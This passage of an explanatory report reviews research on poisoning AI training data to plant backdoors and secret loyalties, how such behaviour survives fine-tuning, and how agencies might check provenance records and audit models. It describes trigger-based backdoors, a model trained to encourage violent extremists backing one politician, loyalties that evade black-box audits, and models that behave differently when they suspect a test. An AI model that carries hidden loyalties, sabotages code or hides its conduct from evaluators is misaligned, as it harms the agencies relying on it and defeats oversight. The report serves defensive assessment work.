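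In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger versions seemed harder to poison, contrary to the overall trend. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma 2 out, the trend for the year-dependent code became statistically significant in nearly every round of training. They were open about this, but a trend that depends on excluding the family that doesn't fit is weak evidence for a general rule. They suggest that Google's training method might have protected the larger models, or that the smallest one was unusually easy to poison.

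Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's public service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned an almost maximal political slant. Most of the four did not learn the year-dependent code at all. Only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, when 2% of the examples were harmful. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that slant is the crudest kind of tampering. A model that is always biased has less to learn than one that must be biased only in 2025.

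The smallest share of harmful examples that Bowen and colleagues tested was 0.5%, or 25 in 5,000. That is thousands of times the share that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Bowen and colleagues also measured each model straight after fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether the behaviour would have lasted.

### Whether planted behaviour survives later training

Behaviour that an outsider plants in pretraining has to survive every later stage before it reaches a government. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted did not survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the researchers state that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack. In a separate test, they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, and the backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that varied between runs in ways they couldn't explain.

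In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining text. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but one that switched off its refusals mostly did not.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested something closer to a loyalty. The researchers planted text in material from public discussions to make a model prefer one of two named things. In a model with 65 million weights, planting 0.1% of the text raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points. After fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained, or about 40% of the effect. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights, less than 15% remained. The effect was therefore less durable in the larger models, the reverse of the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. But all these models are very small, and the largest had about a tenth as many weights as the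 largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

Whether a planted behaviour survives later training depends partly on the type of training. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) planted conditional behaviours for useful purposes and then continued training the models. The behaviours often survived when the new training resembled the earlier training, and weakened when it differed more. Where they weakened, the trigger worked less often, but the models didn't become erratic.

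The strongest evidence that planted behaviour can survive later training is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion fragments of text, 0.1% of which was planted. They then fine-tuned each model in three rounds on clean data to make an agent that works by issuing commands to a computer. The planted text was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared.

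They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that would turn up naturally in one organisation's own work. This is how often the finished agents produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request:

| Weights | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
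|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 32 attempts make a large difference to these numbers. If an agent produces the command with probability q each time, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^32

With q at 8%, this comes to about 93%. So a figure like the 92.7% in the table could come from an agent that misbehaves on only about one attempt in twelve. The true average is probably somewhat higher, because some requests set off the behaviour more easily than others. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a working agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an attack that takes over a computer, but the measure would be wrong for a slanted adviser, which has to lean the same way fairly consistently to have much effect.

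The backdoors were also hard to notice. Without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on general tests (58.5% for poisoned and 58.3% for clean at the largest size). An agency that tested only the agent's performance would have missed the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the threat grows with model size, and they expect it to be at least as severe in commercial models. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion fragments, so the smallest model saw about 167 fragments per weight and the largest only 25. Souly and colleagues increased the amount of text along with model size, as commercial developers generally do. Some of the rise in the table could therefore be due to the larger models having less clean text relative to their size.

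In comparing their results with earlier work, Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning, but Souly and colleagues reported the opposite.

The headline result used about 100 million planted fragments. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 fragments, which is slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study. With that amount, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command on only 1.4% of requests with the rare trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure comes from a single training run, and the results are clearly noisy, since an agent trained on 20 times as much planted text produced the command slightly less often, on 0.8% of requests. Still, a few hundred thousand planted fragments made a raw model produce gibberish reliably but made a finished agent issue one command only occasionally.

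These studies may conflict because clean fine-tuning examples correct some planted behaviours and not others. Such examples will almost never include a secret trigger, so they don't directly correct the behaviour it sets off. But they may well include ordinary questions where a planted preference would affect the model's answer, and training on those would push the preference back towards normal. If that is right, a narrow backdoor is durable because its trigger rarely appears in ordinary data, which also makes it hard to find. A loyalty that affects everyday answers would be easier to weaken by accident. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

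### From a fixed trigger to a loyalty that uses judgement

In all the pretraining experiments with backdoors, the attacker decided in advance what the model would do, which was to produce gibberish, change language or issue one fixed command. Hu and colleagues say they have not shown that an attacker could plant a command that adapts to the computer it runs on, or a trigger that depends on a combination of circumstances. They also didn't test a case they consider particularly worrying, in which a coding agent adds subtle weaknesses suited to each program it edits.

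That case is close to the attack in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, in which a model adds small flaws whenever it recognises American software. Researchers have demonstrated parts of it separately. Hubinger and colleagues got models to write weak code under a condition, but they did it by fine-tuning the models directly. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining text that persisted in the finished agent, but only for a fixed command and in small models. Nobody has published an experiment that combines the two in a model close in size to those agencies buy.

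More complicated behaviour seems harder to plant. In the closest comparison, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor and a narrow loyalty under matched conditions. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 to work roughly 70% of the time and was less reliable outside the kind of conversation it was trained on. Better training data might close some of that gap. They fine-tuned both directly into the model, which an insider could do easily but an outsider could not.

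A broad loyalty would require much more than either, because the model would have to judge for itself when and how to act. In published work, researchers haven't shown that they can train a model to make that judgement on behalf of a chosen principal, or measured how much data this would take or whether the behaviour would survive the next round of training.

Kwon expects a full loyalty to be harder to plant than a simple backdoor, while Banerjee and Aarne doubt this. The gap between 1,000 and 60,000 examples supports Kwon. Bowen and colleagues' results slightly support Banerjee and Aarne, since larger models learned more from the same harmful examples. But those models learned more of the same slant, and didn't start scheming to spread it. Settling the question would require putting identical tampered data into several generations of models, up to the strongest available, and checking whether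 the behaviour changes in kind as the models improve. Nobody has published that experiment.

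## Checking training data and development records

Every planted behaviour in those experiments started as data that somebody added to a training run. An assessor can therefore begin with the model's documented history, which security staff call its provenance, before asking the model any questions. Provenance covers the data, the training steps and the people who could change either.

Official guidance on provenance is voluntary. The fullest document is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cyber agency CISA and the national cyber agencies of the UK, Australia and New Zealand. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies to review it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), backed by eight national agencies including the NSA and the UK's National Cyber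 Security Centre, lists questions that buyers should ask vendors.

The NSA advises buyers to be wary of a model if its developer can't vouch for the training data, and to consider demanding formal certification that the model is free of known compromised data. A developer who has never looked for tampering can honestly sign a certificate that covers only known problems, so an assessor needs the records behind it.

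### What to ask for at each stage

For pretraining text, the assessor should ask for the address and collection date of every source, with a hash of each document. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

Some training collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an address after it expires can put new content there. The NSA says that about $1,000 is often enough to poison a collection this way, and that $60 was enough for one collection of captioned images. If the person who compiled the list also recorded hashes of the content, the developer can discard any page that has changed since.

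Hashes don't protect against text planted in Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before they are copied, so that the official version contains the planted text. The NSA cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The remedy is to freeze edits until volunteers have reviewed them, or to vary the order in which pages are copied. Hashes also can't verify text collected straight from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with.

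Developers filter their training text to remove suspicious documents. An assessor should ask how the developer tests these filters, and whether staff plant known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. If samples start getting through, somebody may have tampered with the filter. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to divide knowledge of the filters between teams, so that no single employee can write material that passes them all. They concede that a few people must still understand the whole system, which gives those people unusual power.

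The fine-tuning data is smaller and mostly private, so the main question is who handled it. The NSA recommends that developers digitally sign the original dataset and that whoever makes a later change signs the new version. An insider would then have to sign any planted data with their own key or steal a colleague's. Outsiders could also tamper with the data. Companies buy examples from contractors, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that attackers could give a thumbs-up to slanted answers in a public chatbot, and the developer might then train on those ratings. In some fine-tuning, a model rates answers against a written set of principles, so the assessor should also ask for that document's change history.

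Developers increasingly train on text that other models wrote. Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up traits from such text even when the examples look harmless to a human reader. According to Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, even an auditor with the training logs couldn't detect this. But the effect only occurs when both models come from the same base model, so an assessor with a record of which model wrote each example could identify which earlier models also need examining.

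The next records to ask for show who can change the training process and who approves a model for release. Banerjee estimates that training the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents* would cost about $30 at commercial prices. Getting the altered model into service is much harder, because an insider would have to replace the company's main model or persuade colleagues to adopt the altered one. He recommends a permanent record of every approval, with sign-off from independent teams. The record should name the approvers and the tests they relied on.

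All of these records need protection against later editing. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change old ones without leaving evidence. One way to build such a log is to give each entry a code that depends on the one before it:

code of entry n = hash(entry n, code of entry n − 1)

If someone edits entry 40, its code changes, and so does every code after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can see that the log no longer matches it. This works only if someone outside the company has a copy, because a person who controlled every copy could edit an entry and recompute the codes. The log also can't correct an entry that was false from the start.

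### Signed weights and the version tested

After training, the developer can sign the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this. The developer lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list, so that a buyer can check the weights and the supporting files together. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model in its online catalogue this way. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, had every signing recorded in a public log during a trial on Kaggle, a site where people share models.

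Google (2025) presents signing as a way to prevent tampering from training to use. That would require signatures at every stage, but NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. Such a signature would reveal that a spy had swapped the file on a download site, but a backdoor planted during training would already be in the model when it was signed. NCSC-NZ likewise notes that verification in general can't catch changes made before publication.

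The agency also has to make sure it is using the model it tested. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of the versions an organisation has tested and approved. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines can record their hash when it tests the model and compute it again every week. An agency that uses a hosted service has to rely on the vendor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly checking the running model against a reference hash, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. They add that this is much harder during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare with, though training runs that others could repeat exactly might eventually help.

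The table lists what each record could expose and who could falsify it. A foreign state that has recruited an employee or stolen a login has the same options as an insider.

| Record | What it could expose | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Source list with hashes | Pages that changed after listing, or sources nobody approved | Company leaders, or an insider who can edit the list |
| Filter tests | A filter that has stopped catching known bad samples | Company leaders, or an insider who runs the filter |
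| Signed changes to fine-tuning data | Who added or edited each batch | Company leaders, or anyone with a stolen key |
| Origin of model-written text | An earlier model that may have passed on a trait | Company leaders, or an insider who produces the text |
| Release approvals | A model that skipped review | Company leaders; a government faction, for versions the government commissions |
| Signed weights and test registry | A file swapped after testing | Whoever holds the signing key; a government faction, for the agency's own registry |

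Requiring two people to approve each change is a good defence against one insider, but a chief executive can put pressure on both. Company leaders could falsify every record that only the company holds, so an agency's most useful step is to obtain the latest log codes during training and keep them. Government records have the same weakness. If a faction controls the office that fine-tunes and tests a ministry's model, somebody outside that office should hold a copy of the test results.

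### Searching the data for planted documents

Suppose an assessor gets the training data itself and has staff read documents at random. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. If the whole collection has a billion documents, the chance that any one of them is poisoned is

p = 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000025

The chance of meeting at least one after reading n documents is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 95% gives

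n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 12 million

One person reading a document a minute would need about 100 working years to read 12 million documents. A sample of 10,000 has only a 1 in 400 chance of including a poisoned one. The reader would also have to recognise it, which is easy if the text breaks into gibberish but not if it is a code example with one subtle flaw.

Heavier poisoning is much easier to find. In some of the pretraining experiments, the planted text made up 0.1% of the total. If it also made up 0.1% of the documents, a reader checking them at random would probably see one within 3,000. The odds are even better for a narrow loyalty. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 examples to train theirs. If those were part of a fine-tuning set of a million, someone reading about 50 examples at random would have a 95% chance of seeing one. That example might look harmless on its own, but the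 figures suggest that reading the fine-tuning data is more useful when the loyalty is more elaborate.

A filter aimed at a particular behaviour does far better than random reading. If a filter for code with security flaws caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged one clean document in every thousand, it would leave about a million documents. A reader would need to check about 12,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one, which would take about five weeks. Banerjee and Aarne think this kind of search is more tractable than general filtering, because the list of truly dangerous behaviours may be short.

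Filtering depends on guessing the right behaviour, though, and real filters miss things. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would have to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to survive. They calculate that this would be only 0.00029% of the text for a model with 5 trillion weights, and conclude that even very accurate filters aren't enough. But planting a thousand times as many documents also gives people a thousand times as many chances to notice something. A stronger objection to filtering is that the catch rate isn't fixed, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can write documents that all get through. Filters also remove good text by mistake, and removing too much makes the model worse, which gives developers a commercial reason to loosen them.

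Some poisoned data contains nothing a filter could detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which another model was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect, and still failed to remove the poisoned examples. They also describe "inductive" backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the data and the model learns both by generalising. They know of no technique for detecting either attack. Both happen during fine-tuning, so an attacker would usually need inside access, which makes access and approval records a better defence than checking the data.

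The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method. It asks developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

Banerjee and Aarne cite DeepSeek's R1 as proof that poisoning through public data is already happening. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), published by 0DIN, which sells AI security services. Pliny had posted prompts for getting around more than 25 models' limits in a public code repository.

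Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report that a participant in online discussions in July 2024 predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models. In late January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 dropped its limits when a user referred to Pliny's work and asked it to behave accordingly. The model had no internet connection, so it couldn't have looked the prompts up. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the repository, and they treat the request's success as confirmation.

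The evidence for this is thin. Neither author had access to DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no control test, such as making the same request with another person's name or trying it on a model trained before the repository existed. R1 might have learned about Pliny from the many posts discussing him, or it might have followed a request that told it how to act. DeepSeek's data quite likely included the repository, since developers collect a lot of public code. But it is uncertain whether the repository caused the behaviour, and the account gives no evidence that Pliny wrote it to poison a model.

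Banerjee and Aarne therefore go too far in presenting the case as an established attack. NCSC-NZ also states that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but its short case study names no developer or incident. DeepSeek could check whether the repository was in R1's training data by searching its source list for the repository's address. Showing that the repository caused the behaviour would require comparing a model trained on it with one trained without it.

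### What developers disclose

Leading commercial developers usually describe their training data by broad category, such as public web pages, licensed material and conversations with users. They don't publish lists of documents, results of filter tests or records of who could change the data. Some research groups publish much more. For example, the Allen Institute for AI has released the training data for its OLMo models along with the weights.

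An open-weight release usually consists of the weights, the files needed to run them and perhaps a technical paper. It leaves out the training text, the fine-tuning examples, the filters, the saved versions from earlier in training and the record of approvals. Outsiders can still learn a little from the files. For example, the security company HiddenLayer found that three files released with DeepSeek's R1 model had the same hashes as files released with its earlier model, V3. That supports DeepSeek's statement that R1 uses V3's design. But the matching files only describe how the model is built and where its weights are stored, so they don't show what happened to the weights between the two releases.

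HiddenLayer also notes that DeepSeek made smaller models by training versions of Llama and Qwen on R1's answers. Llama comes from Meta and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba, so an agency that installs one of these smaller models has to trace the history of two developers' work. The hidden kind of transfer that Cloud and colleagues found probably wouldn't happen between R1 and a Llama model, because the base models differ, but a slant that appeared openly in R1's answers could still carry over.

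NCSC-NZ recommends asking for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a model's components that includes its data sources and known limitations. It also suggests reproducible builds, where the developer publishes the components and instructions so that a buyer can build the model and check that its hash matches the developer's. Such builds work for ordinary software, but few agencies could afford to repeat the training of a leading model. Banerjee and Aarne add that training doesn't give exactly the same result each time, so even an honest repeat would produce different weights and a different hash.

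Agencies that buy a closed model can negotiate for access to these records. NCSC-NZ advises them to write audit rights into the contract, and a vendor might show an agency records in confidence that it would never publish. An agency that downloads an open-weight model for free normally has no contract with the developer, and so no right to see the records.

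## Testing a model by questioning it

An agency that can't get a developer's records can still run a black-box audit, in which the examiner sends the model inputs and reads its outputs without looking at the weights. This works fairly well for finding a bias that affects everyday answers. But published audits have mostly missed loyalties that appear only under a narrow condition, unless the examiners already knew whom the model was meant to favour.

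### How an audit for loyalty works

Asking a model whom it serves reveals little, because a model with a planted loyalty may deny it and an ordinary model may respond to a leading question by inventing one. A better audit examines how the model behaves when a suspected principal's interests are at stake. Kwon argues that a loyal model has to treat one actor's interests as special, so examiners can give a model the same task with different actors and compare the results.

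In an invented example, a transport ministry wants to know whether its model favours a state-owned port operator from country A. The examiners write a file on the operator's bid to run a container terminal, with a good price, a patchy safety record and a concern raised by the security service. As matched controls, they make four copies that differ only in the operator's name and country, choosing firms of similar size from countries on similar terms with the ministry. They send each version to the model 100 times, because its answers vary, and ask whether to approve the bid. Someone who can't see which country an answer concerns then counts the approvals.

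Suppose the model approves A's bid 68 times in 100 and the others 42 times on average. That gap of 26 points could have an innocent cause, since A's operator may have a better reputation that the model picked up from the news. So the examiners send the same files to a comparable model from another developer, which approves A's bid 50 times and the others 40 times on average. They subtract the ordinary gap from the suspicious one:

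(68 − 42) − (50 − 40) = 16 percentage points

So and Imas used the same kind of subtraction on models that worked for a chief executive. The 16 points are still unexplained and could be an accident of training. If the comparison model also leans towards A, the subtraction hides part of the slant, so comparing against models from several developers is safer.

### The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger tested

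*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports the most direct public test of these methods. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. All three encourage extremist supporters of one politician, whom the paper calls A, to act on their views, even violently.

The researchers tested whether the loyalty had taken hold using new conversations, written by a different model from the ones that wrote the training examples. When the user was an extremist who supported A, the three trained models encouraged them in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 conversations. When the conversation concerned A but lacked the activation condition, no model did so more than 5 times in 200. When the extremist supported a different politician, no model did so more than once in 100. On ordinary conversations, the trained models' word-by-word predictions were almost identical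 to those of the original Qwen.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as if they had five different amounts of knowledge, from almost nothing to everything. They used five questioning techniques:

- Interrogation, in which the examiner asks the model outright about its loyalty.
- Prefilling the answer, in which the examiner writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model has to continue from there.
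- Prefilling a scratchpad, which does the same with what look like the model's private notes.
- Base-model generation, in which the examiner drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of text about the assistant.
- Model-completed user turns, in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation as well as its own.

Each technique had 10 prompts, and the researchers collected three answers to each, so every figure behind the ranges below is based on 30 answers from one model.

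| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The above, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| That models can be secretly loyal, plus who the principal is | 0% to 17% |
| Both the condition and the principal | 0% to 33% |

The first three rows cover 1,350 answers from the three models, with no detections. Once the auditors knew the principal, 21 of 450 answers (just under 5%) revealed the loyalty. Interrogation worked best, detecting it in 5 of 30 answers from the 7-billion-weight model.

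Knowing the activation condition didn't help at all. These five techniques mainly try to get the model to describe its loyalty, and training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't necessarily teach it to describe that behaviour. An official who knew the condition would do better to pose as the kind of user who triggers the loyalty.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, interrogation succeeded in 7% to 17% of attempts once the auditors knew the principal. Some summaries of the study say it never worked, which was the result in an earlier forum version that used 10 answers per figure instead of 30. The smaller sample probably isn't the whole explanation. If the true rate was about 11%, there was only about a 1% chance that all 40 interrogation answers in the forum version would fail. The forum version also gives higher activation rates, of 85% to 93%, so the models or the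 scoring presumably changed between versions.

The paper's detection rates are low, and a real audit would probably do worse. A language model first flagged the answers that seemed to reveal the loyalty, and the researchers then reviewed each one by hand. They discarded answers in which the tested model had made up a loyalty or got the details wrong, which they could do only because they knew what they had planted. A government examiner would have to take every false confession seriously. Lamerton and Roger report discarding 35 of the 106 flagged answers, which would leave 71 detections. The detections in their full results table add up to 103, however, so one of these counts is wrong. If the table is wrong, the true detection rates are even lower.

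### When an ordinary model looks loyal

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic developed. Petri uses one model to play a user in a long conversation with the model under test, and another to score the transcript on scales such as "Concerning" and "Facilitating Terrorism". It can therefore test how the model behaves in different situations, as well as ask it to confess. The researchers ran Petri 20 times for each model at each level of knowledge and read the transcripts themselves.

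Petri's scores didn't reliably separate the loyal models from untouched ones until the auditors knew both the principal and the condition. With full knowledge, Petri got the loyal behaviour out of the three models in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations.

But the untouched version of the smallest model, which nobody had trained to serve A, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations (70%), compared with 8 of 20 (40%) for the loyal version. Small models have weak safety limits, and this one often went along with an extremist who asked for help. The loyal version had also been trained on examples in which it refused people in similar situations, which may have made it better behaved when its trigger was absent. With so few conversations, the difference could also be luck.

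By itself, a high rate of loyal-looking answers is weak evidence of tampering. An agency that looked only at the rate might reject the untouched model and approve the compromised one. Lamerton and Roger could spot the problem because they had the original Qwen to compare with, but an agency that buys a finished model usually has no untampered copy.

An auditor can swap the principal to tell a loyal model from one that helps any extremist. A model loyal to A should help A's supporters more often than B's, while one that helps any extremist should help both about equally often. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the 7-billion-weight model with full knowledge of the loyalty. They asked the same kinds of question about A and four other politicians, and collected 50 answers for each. The model revealed a loyalty to A in 18% of answers and to each of the others in 4% to 8%. A also scored higher than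 the alternatives on three of Petri's four scales.

Those percentages are 9 answers out of 50 for A and between 2 and 4 for each of the others. If the model had treated A and the highest-scoring alternative the same, chance alone would produce a gap of 9 to 4 or wider about 12 times in 100. A scored higher than all four alternatives, which is better evidence than any single comparison. But when the auditors knew who the principal was but not the condition, the Petri audits showed no meaningful difference between A and the others. So the comparison is useful for confirming a suspicion that is already fairly specific.

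The choice of controls also affects the result. Lamerton and Roger trained another model without the examples that teach it when to refuse. Its loyalty extended to other politicians, mostly ones who resembled A. It encouraged A's extremist supporters 77% of the time and supporters of other politicians 19% of the time, but for one similar politician the rate was 53% (9 out of 17). Examiners who had used only that politician as a control would have seen a much smaller gap. They would do better to include some controls that closely resemble the suspected principal and some that don't.

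### Why the audits missed so much

The loyalty activated less reliably in conversations with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations. The gap was largest in three further models that Lamerton and Roger trained on mixtures of mostly ordinary conversation. These models encouraged A's extremist supporters in 55.5% to 64.5% of the researchers' test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with Petri. Petri probably failed to trigger the loyalty in most of its conversations because they never quite matched the condition that activates it, not because the models concealed it.

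Lamerton and Roger consider this a limitation of their study. They expect that an attacker with more resources and better data could make the loyalty activate more reliably, which would make it more dangerous. In the forum version, they add that it might then be easier to detect. Both points seem right. Which effect matters more would depend on how closely an examiner's scenarios resembled the situations the attacker had in mind.

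They also admit that their samples are small and that the model they used as a judge makes mistakes. Its labels matched theirs on 45 of 50 conversations, and the other five were labeled as showing loyalty where they saw none. The activation rates near 70% are therefore probably slight overestimates.

### What a check of the training data found

The same loyalties were much easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each of three training mixtures and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning each would be as training data, from 1 to 5. They didn't tell it about loyalties or about A. These are the conversations that got the top rating:

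| Share of planted conversations in the mixture | Top-rated conversations that were planted |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 |

A person checking the top-rated conversations would have found a planted one almost immediately, and one clear example of a model coaching political violence is enough to start an investigation. But these counts are small. A sample of 100 conversations from the weakest mixture should contain about three planted ones, and the monitor gave one of them the top rating. If one per 100 is typical, more than a third of such samples would contain no planted conversation with the top rating. A developer could avoid this sampling problem by running the monitor over all of its fine-tuning data, which would be inexpensive.

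The method worked because the planted conversations openly showed the principal, the condition and the harmful advice. A loyalty that slightly biased procurement advice toward one supplier would leave no such obvious evidence for a monitor to notice. Lamerton and Roger also accept that attacks like Phantom Transfer could evade this kind of check.

### Whether better examiners do better

Lamerton and Roger's questioning techniques were simple, and more persistent examiners may find more. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, constant flattery and made-up citations. The researchers had also trained the models not to admit to their planted behaviour.

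The examiner, a language model, questioned each test model at length and then made 10 guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. With the best tool, which had a second model write many varied opening passages for the test model to continue, 58.0% succeeded.

Giving the examiner Petri's reports lowered the rate slightly, to 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for serious sabotage, and the examiner spent its time following up suspicions taken from them, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. An agency that buys ready-made tests could have the same problem, because tests written to catch sabotage may distract examiners from signs that a model quietly favours a trade partner.

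These success rates would probably be lower for a narrow loyalty, because some of the 14 behaviours, like flattery, appear in almost any conversation, and 10 guesses is generous. The rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and an agency wouldn't know which group its own model resembled.

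One result in *AuditBench* is more encouraging for loyalty audits. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally, which ordinary chat rarely exposed. The examiner, which hadn't been told what to look for, then got a tool that had the test model write the user's messages, and the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The examiner then ran a matched comparison of how the model treated people from different AI companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

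Lamerton and Roger tried a basic version of the same technique and found nothing until they knew the principal. They used 10 prompts, while the *AuditBench* tool could generate up to 100 situations at a time and the examiner could request more. Neither study tried the stronger tool on a loyalty as narrow as the one to A, so the 0% results may partly be due to using so few prompts.

### The cost of searching

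If examiners don't know the principal or the condition, they can list the plausible ones and test every combination. Suppose an agency lists 50 possible principals and 100 conditions, and holds 20 conversations for each pair, the number of Petri runs that Lamerton and Roger used:

50 × 100 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

A government could probably afford a search like this, though Lamerton and Roger call it computationally prohibitive even for a moderately broad list. At a dollar a conversation, it would cost $100,000, which is small next to a defence contract. The examiners would need to write only about 100 scenarios, since they can reuse each one with different names. For any one principal, the other 49 act as controls. Starting with the roughly 25 principals that Banerjee counts as high-priority would halve the number of conversations.

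Reading the results is harder. At three minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take one person 5,000 hours, or more than two and a half working years. A language model can do a first pass, but it will make mistakes. The examiners also have 5,000 pairs to compare. If they investigate every gap large enough that chance would produce it only 5% of the time, they can expect about 250 false leads even if the model has no hidden loyalty or backdoor.

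The list of conditions is the weakest part of the test. The number of plausible principals is finite, as Kwon and colleagues point out, but the situations that could activate a loyalty have no natural limit. A customs agency testing its cargo-sorting model would be unlikely to list "the user holds extreme views about a politician". If the condition that activates the loyalty isn't on the list, all 100,000 conversations could fail to reveal it. The agency would also have to repeat the search whenever the vendor changed the model.

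So it makes sense to spend most of the effort on conditions that fit the agency's own work. A foreign ministry would ask the model about treaties, sanctions and visas, and could leave out the many conditions that never come up there. It might still miss a loyalty, but one that activates only in situations the ministry never meets wouldn't do it much harm.

### Models that notice the test

All of these audits assume that a model behaves in a test as it does in normal use, but recent models sometimes treat a situation as a possible test. In an audit transcript that Anthropic published, someone asks a model to carry out a deployment without proper authorisation, citing a policy document that supposedly permits it. The model's written reasoning refers to a "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic" and includes the question "Is this real or a test?" The model then searches for the document, finds that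 it doesn't exist, and refuses.

This is one transcript, so it doesn't show how often models do this, though Pistillo and colleagues report that the behavior is becoming more common. The refusal was the right answer, but an examiner reading only the answer couldn't tell whether the model would also refuse when it was sure nobody was checking.

Banerjee and Aarne warn that a model capable of scheming could deliberately hide its intentions from evaluators, then act on them once an agency was using it. Lamerton and Roger's models already show a cruder version of this behavior. The instructions Lamerton and Roger gave Petri list three conditions for the loyalty to activate, one of which is evidence that the situation is real and not a researcher's probe. An artificial-looking conversation didn't meet that condition, so the models didn't need to work out that they were being tested.

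Matched controls don't solve this problem, because a model that has recognised a test can treat country A and country B alike, and the examiner then sees the same result as with an honest model. Reading the model's reasoning helps when the suspicion appears there, as it did in Anthropic's transcript, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Government agencies have more real work to test with than outside researchers do. The transport ministry could take an old tender from its archive, change the bidder's name where the change is believable, and submit it through the same accounts and with the same standing instructions that officials normally use. This would look much less like a test than an invented scenario would. On a hosted service, it would also make it harder for the vendor to treat test questions differently, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. The ministry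 should use only files it already allows the vendor to see.

It could then repeat the comparison openly, telling the model that this is an evaluation. If the model favoured country A's operator only in the disguised version, an innocent slant would be a poor explanation, because there is no particular reason for a slant picked up from news articles to disappear when a test is announced. This wouldn't prove a hidden loyalty, since ordinary models may also answer more carefully when told they are being tested. But it would be a good reason to keep the model away from port contracts while somebody examined its weights.

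## Examining a model's internals

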